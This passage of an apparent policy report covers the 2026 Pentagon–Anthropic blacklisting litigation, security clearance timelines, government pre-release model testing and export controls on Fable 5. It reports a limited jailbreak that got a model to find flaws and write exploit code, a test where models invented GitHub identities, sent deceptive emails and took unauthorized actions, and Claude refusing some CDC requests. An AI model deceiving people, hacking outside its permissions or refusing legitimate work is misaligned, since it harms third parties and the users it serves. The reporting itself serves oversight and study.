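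Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. A hearing before the designation could have quickly established this. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of the company, which Lin did not accept as grounds for such broad penalties. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered calling Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

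### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

On April 8, however, three judges declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while that case went on. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result of the two cases, contractors could do business with Anthropic but could not use its models on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported.

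The same judges ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. For Katsas, the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They used dictionary definitions of "manipulate" (to skillfully arrange or control something) and "deny" (to decline to grant it). Under those definitions, Anthropic controls the product in a way that can deny the Pentagon a function, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

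The majority answered the point that Anthropic can't touch a model it has delivered. It said the Pentagon cannot rely forever on models "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train those. This is the best part of the opinion, because at the pace of releases in 2026, a military that stayed with the March version would soon have fallen behind. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". But every lab trains its next model privately, so the concern would also apply to Anthropic's replacement.

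Katsas also noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one 2025 incident in the record, the ordinary commercial model declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is evidence that safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different model made for different users.

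The two courts disagreed more directly on the constitutional questions. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, not because of the company's opinions. It also held that the need for speed justified giving the company a hearing afterward. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating on the day the notice arrived.

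#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the 2018 law. Congress listed sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions and extracting data, and then added "or otherwise manipulate". She reasoned that "manipulate" should therefore mean the same kind of act as the others in the list. She concluded that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She thought the legislative history supported this reading, since it pointed toward "nefarious actors".

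A contractor who openly enforces a limit in a signed agreement does not deceive anyone. Henderson wrote that, under the majority's definition, such a contractor would be certain to manipulate its product, because it is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers too strict. She expected the next supplier to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

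The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the 2010 law has "adversary". Yet the majority's definition covers almost any software company, because most of them control how their products work and most licenses forbid something. A supplier's main remaining protection would be the requirement that officials find a real security need and no reasonable alternative, but the majority deferred heavily to them on both. It allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude outright rather than accept the delay of examining each contractor's use of it. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that honest license terms could now expose a vendor to exclusion.

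The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so both results can stand for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), agrees with Henderson that the legislative record supports a narrower reading of the law than dictionary definitions do. The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

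### Terms that might have settled it sooner

Several of the disputes arose because the two sides had no agreed way to handle an exception, a question or a new version. These disputes had little to do with whether the military should have autonomous weapons.

| What went wrong | A term that could have helped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic offered exceptions by phone, in real time | A named official may approve an emergency exception and must tell the lab within days |
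| An executive questioned a contractor about an operation | The lab sends such questions to one Pentagon official with the right clearance |
| The Pentagon feared hidden limits in new versions | The lab discloses known refusals, and the agency tests each version before accepting it |
| The Pentagon feared losing Claude during an operation | The agency may keep running its accepted version for a year after the contract ends |
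| Nobody had settled what counted as mass surveillance | The contract includes a definition with examples, and a cleared panel rules on new cases within 48 hours |

The emergency exception would probably have helped most. It would have met the Pentagon's main practical objection, that a commander might have to wait for a company's permission, and the lab would still have learned when someone crossed a limit. If the Pentagon used the exception too often, the lab could decline to renew. Anthropic might have objected that the exception would make the limits too weak. For autonomous weapons, that objection would have been reasonable, because much of what happens in a war could count as an emergency. For surveillance of Americans, a limit with an exception that required a report each time would have been quite a strong safeguard.

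The right to keep an accepted version would have required less of both sides. Anthropic could not switch off a delivered model anyway, so it would have given up almost nothing by putting this right in writing. Doing so would have addressed the Pentagon's worst fear before Michael wrote his memo.

An exit clause would also have had a legal benefit. Both supply chain laws require a finding that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, and an agreed plan to replace the supplier within six months would be strong evidence that there was one. But a contract can't stop an official from using a power that Congress has granted, and the majority in Washington might still have deferred to Hegseth.

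None of these terms would have resolved the disagreement over who decides. They also wouldn't have helped much if Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. In that case, the Pentagon punished the company even though the draft contract was nearly finished. Contract terms can prevent misunderstandings and make a separation easier, but protection against retaliation has to come from courts or Congress.

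### What the break cost

The Pentagon lost a supplier it had praised, and did so during a war. Its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. The staff doing this work had less time to evaluate and install new models as they came out. OpenAI was ready to step in, which limited the damage. The government also kept returning to Anthropic for what it could not easily get elsewhere. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, although the agency is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk.

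Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it between half and all of its income from defense-related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September the company said it had already lost billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check that figure. The injunction blocked the broadest measures after a month, and the company still grew fast enough to attract record demand for its shares.

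Anthropic stood to earn at most $200 million over two years from the Pentagon agreement, and even the lower projections of its losses were many times that. A lab deciding whether to sell to the military now has to consider what a failed negotiation might do to the rest of its business. Some labs may accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes, and others may avoid defense work altogether.

Contractors had no part in the dispute but had to find out where their products used Claude, sometimes through several layers of suppliers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law doesn't require them to stop for work unrelated to defense, but a company may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove which projects used it.

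Both courts moved quickly by their own standards, taking 171 days from filing to judgment in California and 200 in Washington. Further appeals could last for years, and by then neither side will want the version of Claude in dispute.

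## Clearing people, buildings and computer systems

To replace Claude, the Pentagon needed both contracts with other labs and security approvals. Before a lab can support a model on a classified network, its engineers and the company itself need security clearances, and an official has to authorize the computer system. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes many of these decisions. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA also oversees classified contractors for 35 other agencies.

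| Permission | Who decides | Latest official time | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | DCSA, for most contractors' staff | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret | Set-up time, for each person |
| Facility clearance | DCSA, once an agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company | None published | Set-up time |
| Authorization to operate | The agency that runs the network, or DCSA for a contractor's own classified system | 64 days for contractors' systems | Set-up time for the system, plus per-model time for each new version |

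### Clearing the staff

Engineers need an employer with classified work to sponsor them for a clearance. The engineer fills out a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and DCSA checks records and interviews people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether anything in the file, such as debts, drug use or foreign ties, makes the person too great a risk.

For a Top Secret clearance, starting the case takes 20 days on average, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. For a Secret clearance, the same stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Adjudication now takes longer than investigation, partly because DCSA sped up investigations first. Finished investigations reached adjudicators faster than they could decide the cases, leaving a backlog of about 12,000, according to minutes of a March meeting of NISPPAC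 (2026), a committee of officials and contractors.

Other official figures look better because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts Top Secret-level investigations at 60 days, but counts only the fastest 90 percent. If the 60-day and 97-day averages covered the same cases, the slowest tenth would take about 430 days each. The two don't quite match, since the 97-day figure is for contractors only, but some cases clearly take much longer than the average. AI researchers who have lived abroad are probably more likely to face these delays, because their histories take longer to check.

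In December 2025, GAO found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed were unreliable. Jones noted in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first reported 104 days for Secret clearances in one quarter, then later reported 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies often let people start work after a preliminary determination, which relies on a few early checks and usually takes a fraction of the time that a final decision does. This determination doesn't by itself give access to classified files, but an interim clearance can give access to some of them while the investigation continues.

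The quickest way for a lab to get cleared engineers is to hire people who already have clearances. Within the Department of War, DCSA approves such transfers in about two days. But the government now monitors clearance holders continuously, and an unresolved alert may block a transfer. ExecutiveGov reported that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told NISPPAC's September 2 meeting this had happened to some employees.

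### Clearing the company and its rooms

A facility clearance is a finding that a company may have access to classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor must first explain why the company needs one. DCSA then examines the company's ownership, management and foreign ties, and its key managers apply for personal clearances. The company review and the managers' cases can proceed at the same time, but nobody gets access until both are finished, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*.

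*Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline". The agency does set deadlines for applicants, who must, for example, submit governance documents within 20 days after it accepts the sponsorship. Paperwork is a common cause of delay. According to older DCSA figures reported by JD Supra, the agency rejected 70 percent of packages for new or upgraded clearances, and a package went through 2.5 rounds on average. DCSA is drafting a handbook to reduce paperwork errors.

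Foreign ties could be a particular problem for a frontier lab, which may have investors and customers in dozens of countries. A contractor told NISPPAC that answering one question on the disclosure form, about agreements with foreign persons, could take months of internal work, much of it on irrelevant commercial deals.

A company with a facility clearance still needs physical protection at any site that stores or processes classified material, and a specially accredited room for its most sensitive work. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. The companies they represent want faster service, so this estimate may reflect slower cases than usual, but DCSA offers no average for comparison.

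A lab may be able to avoid building its own secure room. Some cleared companies keep no classified material on their premises and send staff to government sites instead. Congress has also created a pilot program for "Classified Infrastructure as a Service", which lets small contractors and universities work on a provider's cleared systems. A large lab might not qualify, but it can make a similar arrangement with a cloud company.

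### Authorizing the system

An authorization to operate begins with a judgment of how much damage a breach would do. Engineers choose and install security controls to match, and an assessor tests them. A senior official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. For classified systems that contractors run themselves, the process takes DCSA 64 days on average, within its 90-day limit.

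Frontier models usually reach the government's networks through a cloud provider or a specialist intermediary. That company gets its environment authorized, and the lab supplies a model to run inside it. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of the intermediaries, told Fortune (2026) that their market was worth about $2 billion. He has an interest in that estimate, but labs do depend on such companies. Claude was among the few models approved for classified Pentagon networks before the dispute, and it reached them through partners.

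Installing a model in these environments used to be slow. Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

The scope of an authorization determines how much work an agency must repeat for the next model. If the authorization names one model, the agency may have to review the whole package again for a new release. If it covers the environment and sets tests that any new model must pass, the agency only has to repeat the tests. The second approach is much better suited to frontier AI, provided that the agency also tests minor updates. GLM-5.3's hacking score more than doubled from one minor version to the next.

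### Bringing in experts during a crisis

Government may also need temporary help from lab staff, for instance after someone steals a model's weights. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI studied whether agencies could bring in such people within days or weeks. Its researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and reviewed the laws on agency hiring. They outlined seven possible crises and examined two in depth.

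Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. The three most promising legal routes also have gaps:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share an expert's salary with the home institution, but it excludes for-profit companies, and so the frontier labs.
- An agency can appoint a consultant from a company, but not to do work that its regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, allows broader work but has no way to share the cost of a private-sector salary.

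Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026. If an agency had started hiring a specialist on the first day, that person would have arrived between September and December.

The study identifies four further barriers. The first is security clearance, which takes too long and is generally open only to citizens. The second is conflict-of-interest law, because lab employees often own shares or options and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. The third is that agencies have too few hiring managers who can judge AI skills, and the agencies might compete with each other for the same people in an emergency. The fourth is that a lab may need its best staff most during a crisis, when the government also wants to borrow them.

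The exclusion of non-citizens is the hardest of these to fix with money or better management. Many of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, though some have since become citizens. A limited access authorization can let a non-citizen with rare skills see specified secrets, but agencies grant it sparingly and it doesn't cover Top Secret material. In a crisis, officials could give a non-citizen an unclassified version of the problem. That might work for a misbehaving commercial model, but probably not for one that a foreign spy service had tampered with.

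The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts whom the government clears and trains before a crisis, so that they can start work without months of delay. It also suggests keeping contractors on retainer. The evidence comes largely from interviews, so it shows where hiring gets stuck better than how often. But the delays it describes match the official clearance figures.

### A lab with no cleared staff

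Suppose a lab with no cleared employees wants to run its newest model on a Top Secret network, using machines in its own secure room. The table assumes 30 days for an agency to prepare an acceptable sponsorship package and one year for the room, which is the lower end of industry's range. It uses official averages for clearances and system authorization. The last 30 days are the Pentagon's target for new models, because there is no published average. DCSA reviews the company while its managers are being cleared, and the table assumes the review finishes no later than their clearances.

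| Step | Days | Finished, in sequence | Finished, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship package | 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Clearances for key managers | 243 | Day 273 | Day 273 |
| Clearances for engineers | 243 | Day 516 | Day 273 |
| Secure room | 365 | Day 881 | Day 395 |
| Authorization of the system | 64 | Day 945 | Day 459 |
| Approval of the model | 30 | Day 975 | Day 489 |

Doing the work in parallel cuts the total time roughly in half, from 975 days to 489. The launch then has to wait for the room. The clearances are ready 122 days before it, so faster background checks would not bring the launch forward. If the room takes 18 months, the total rises to 1,158 days in sequence and 672 in parallel.

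If the lab instead uses a cloud company's existing room and authorized system, the agency can test the model while DCSA vets the staff. Everything is then ready on day 273. The clearances take the longest in this case, so faster background checks would bring the launch forward.

The cloud company's own cleared staff could load the model even sooner, perhaps within 30 days. But if the model failed on a secret task, nobody at the lab could examine what happened. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for cleared engineers to help the government and for cleared safety researchers to be involved.

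Average clearance times also make a team look easier to assemble than it is. Suppose each engineer has an even chance of getting a clearance within 243 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five members of a team will be cleared by then is about 3 percent. If the lab needs only two engineers and puts six forward, the chance that at least two will be cleared by then is 89 percent. Extra applications add to DCSA's queue, but they are an easy way for a single lab to reduce the risk of delay.

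By day 489, the model the lab started with would be badly out of date, because a lab releasing models at Anthropic's recent pace would have put out about six more flagships. A lab that expects to do classified work should therefore start on the clearances and the room before it has chosen a model. Once these are in place, only the 30-day approval has to be repeated.

### The June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered defense and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and make the best models available "without delay". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them 90 days to plan secure computing centers and 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

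Agencies also had to offer labs help against theft, including threat intelligence and help vetting staff. This could protect the many lab employees who can reach a model's weights but will never need a clearance. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise describes an order to speed up adoption while guarding models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

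The memorandum, too, calls for a reserve. It gave the government's personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts. The office could meet that deadline with a plan and no reservists. The memorandum sets no time limit for clearances and does not change the citizenship rule, so two of the main causes of delay remain.

Under the memorandum, agencies must generally end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. One policy is that no company may be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. A lab could spend more than a year getting cleared and then lose the work in a dispute like Anthropic's.

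### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon had already set a more precise goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange this in the January 9 memo that also demanded "any lawful use" terms, and said a supplier's ability to meet the schedule would be a main criterion in future purchases. The department also called for agencies to accept one another's authorizations quickly, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

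At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, the Pentagon would lack the company's newest flagship model 39 to 54 percent of the time, even with full compliance. That would still be a large improvement on an 18-month delay.

The early evidence on speed is discouraging. In January, Student News Daily's *Supercharging Innovation at the War Department* (2026) said xAI's Grok would go live later that month. OpenAI reached a deal in February to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, according to Parameter's *Military AI Race Heats Up as Pentagon Pushes OpenAI and Anthropic*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both products joined the platform only on August 31. ChatGPT's approval came after "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) and covered only unclassified work.

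*DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its labels for classified environments. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) says it was unclear when the models would be available on those networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September 11, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. That fast-tracked schedule would complete the move about seven months after the break with Anthropic.

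These delays don't prove that the Pentagon is missing its target for new versions, because adding a supplier to a platform is mostly set-up work and later versions could arrive much faster. The memo requires monthly measurements of deployment speed for its main AI projects, including GenAI.mil, but they go to two senior officials and no one is required to publish them. A public list of release and deployment dates would show whether the Pentagon is meeting its target without revealing how the military uses any model.

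### Other ways to save time

Several newer programs address particular steps. The Army launched Project Gatekeeper on October 23 to speed up security approval for software vendors. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army plans to add frontier models to the testing. DCSA has a new design for shared classified sites. The sites would store no data on the premises, and companies could connect to cloud services and networks under a single authorization instead of seeking separate approval for each connection.

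Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, that the Defense Innovation Unit is preparing a contract that would begin personnel clearances for startups sooner. An Air Force pilot program cut the time needed to give contractors access to especially sensitive intelligence by 60 to 80 percent. The official who described the program to NISPPAC said it recovered about $100 million a year in lost work.

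DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes many small decisions and passes the results to a person. This may be true of some checks, but the average Top Secret clearance still took eight months, according to figures DCSA reported in September.

### What the checks protect

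Foreign entities try to get classified information and technology from American companies thousands of times a year, according to GAO. In fiscal 2025, DCSA recorded 815 security violations at cleared contractors, including cases where secret data spilled onto ordinary systems. A frontier lab would be an unusually attractive target, because an intruder might find both government secrets and the weights of a leading model.

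About 98 percent of background checks, for both new applications and reinvestigations, end favorably. If a lab's staff resembled other applicants and 50 of its engineers received interim access, about one would later fail the full check. That person might fail because of unpaid debts rather than work for a foreign intelligence service, and the agency could limit the damage by giving each engineer access to only one project's files. The low failure rate is a reasonable argument for interim access, though it may be low partly because people who expect to fail don't apply.

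A clearance also can't guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden had one when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch problems that appear later, but it has its own backlog. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This backlog is a security risk because someone who has become dangerous may keep their access while an alert waits.

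Oversight of companies is stretched as well. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out about 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025. Its guidelines generally call for a review every 12 or 18 months, which would mean at least 8,300 a year if they applied to every site. Bringing in startups faster without hiring more inspectors would widen that gap. Shared facilities could narrow it by giving inspectors fewer places to visit, but a breach at one could expose several companies' work.

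The safest way to speed up approvals is to cut the time when nobody is checking anything. More adjudicators would shorten the queue of finished investigations awaiting a decision, and better sponsorship forms would avoid repeated rejections. Letting companies certify themselves is riskier. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where they can leave classified material outside a safe. This avoids a wait for DCSA, but the decision is made by a company that profits from a quick approval.

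The Pentagon's waiver board could make either kind of cut. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks as if at war and to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The same rule applies to a model that summarizes manuals and one that helps choose targets, though it is easier to defend for the first. The board could reduce the danger by recording who accepted each risk and setting an expiration date for each waiver.

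## Seeing models before they are released

Clearances and authorizations help an agency use a finished model, but officials need earlier access to catch dangers before the public gets the model. In pre-deployment evaluation, the government or another outside party tests a model before release. CAISI has done this in the United States since 2024, under agreements that no law requires the labs to sign. In June 2026 the government went further, restricting one lab's newest model by order and another's by request.

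### How a government test works

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available for testing since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that cover tests before and after release, along with joint research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that these agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

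The lab then has to supply the right version. Someone trying to learn the worst a model can do needs a copy without safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. NIST reports that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester checking whether the public version is safe needs the safeguards in place and tries to break them. Tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 therefore measure how dangerous the model is, while tests of Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, measure how well Anthropic has contained that danger.

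The lab also has to decide when to hand the model over. An early version leaves time for repairs, but further training may change it. Testing a nearly finished version gives a more reliable result, but by then repairs are expensive and the marketing is ready. Under the review framework the government finished in August, officials reportedly want models as close to launch as possible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

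CAISI focuses on national security risks, including a model's ability to hack or to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In a hacking test, the model might have to find flaws in a program and write code that exploits them. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing time.

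The tests can also cause harm. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off key safeguards to see how well the models could hack. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In another test, a Meta model broke into an outside company's systems after a testing contractor misconfigured the exercise. A government that plans to test more models therefore needs well-isolated computers as much as it needs testers. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

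After a test, the lab decides what to fix. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release. Publishing the results would put some pressure on a lab. But according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June executive order.

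#### Whether CAISI can keep up

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month, including tests done after release. In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together released about 2.8 significant models a month. CAISI would have had to work roughly 40 percent faster to test each of those before release, even if it tested no models from Microsoft, xAI or Meta.

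CAISI's $10 million budget leaves little room for that. NIST's announcement gives no staff numbers, but if an employee costs $200,000 a year including overhead, 50 employees would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for computers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This would help CAISI test more, but also make it dependent on a company whose models it has to judge.

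### What section 3 of the order sets up

Executive Order 14409 put other agencies in charge of the new review process. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design it. They had to consult NIST, but the section doesn't mention CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as industry's main contact for testing.

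The text in the Federal Register lays out four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A lab may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
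4. The lab and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their own systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the process. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

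The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out to clients that the public cannot comment on classified criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. Foreign labs may be especially reluctant to take part, since their governments could object to them handing an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

Section 3 of the order ends with a provision that nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, clearance or permit for releasing a model. This prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a license requirement, but it doesn't take away their powers under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that people often describe. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic. Under section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

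### Why 90 days became 30

Trump declined to sign the 90-day draft on May 21, telling reporters that it might get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published. LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, identified the shorter window as the one significant change.

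KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that some AI companies had wanted an even shorter period, such as 14 days. David Sacks negotiated the 30 days. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he also kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models.

Thirty days looks more like a compromise between 14 and 90 than an estimate of how long a good test takes. It would have been better to time several CAISI evaluations, base the limit on how long they took, and allow an extension when testers found something serious.

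### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before Anthropic released the two models on June 9, the U.S. government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a limited jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

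Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

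#### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate rule lets it require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

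Both were a stretch. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that authority already. The military intelligence rule is about particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national.

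An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The case was still pending when Mayer Brown published its analysis on June 30. Because the government lifted the controls that day, a court may never decide whether they were lawful, and this administration or another could try the same thing again.

#### Whether the danger justified it

Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that several less capable ones could identify them too. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders could check it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

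The government's fear was still reasonable on the first day. Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind a set of safeguards, and someone had just found a way past one of them. Officials did not yet know how much further the technique would go. That uncertainty supports a hold of a few days while CAISI tried to reproduce the result, but not one of almost three weeks.

Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first criterion, which matters most. A scale like this would let the lab and the government debate a specific score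 instead of whether a jailbreak is an emergency. Its weakness is that the labs writing it profit from low scores.

#### The terms of release

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, he lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as ending the license requirement, including for transfers within the country.

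In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It works in more than 99 percent of cases. If it worked in exactly 99 percent, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects the answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary customers.

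According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for withdrawing the model looks weak. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results.

Lutnick's letter also listed broader promises. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. Anthropic's own list was longer. The company said it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign staff to work beside the testers. It would also warn the government about serious jailbreaks and help write a shared industry standard.

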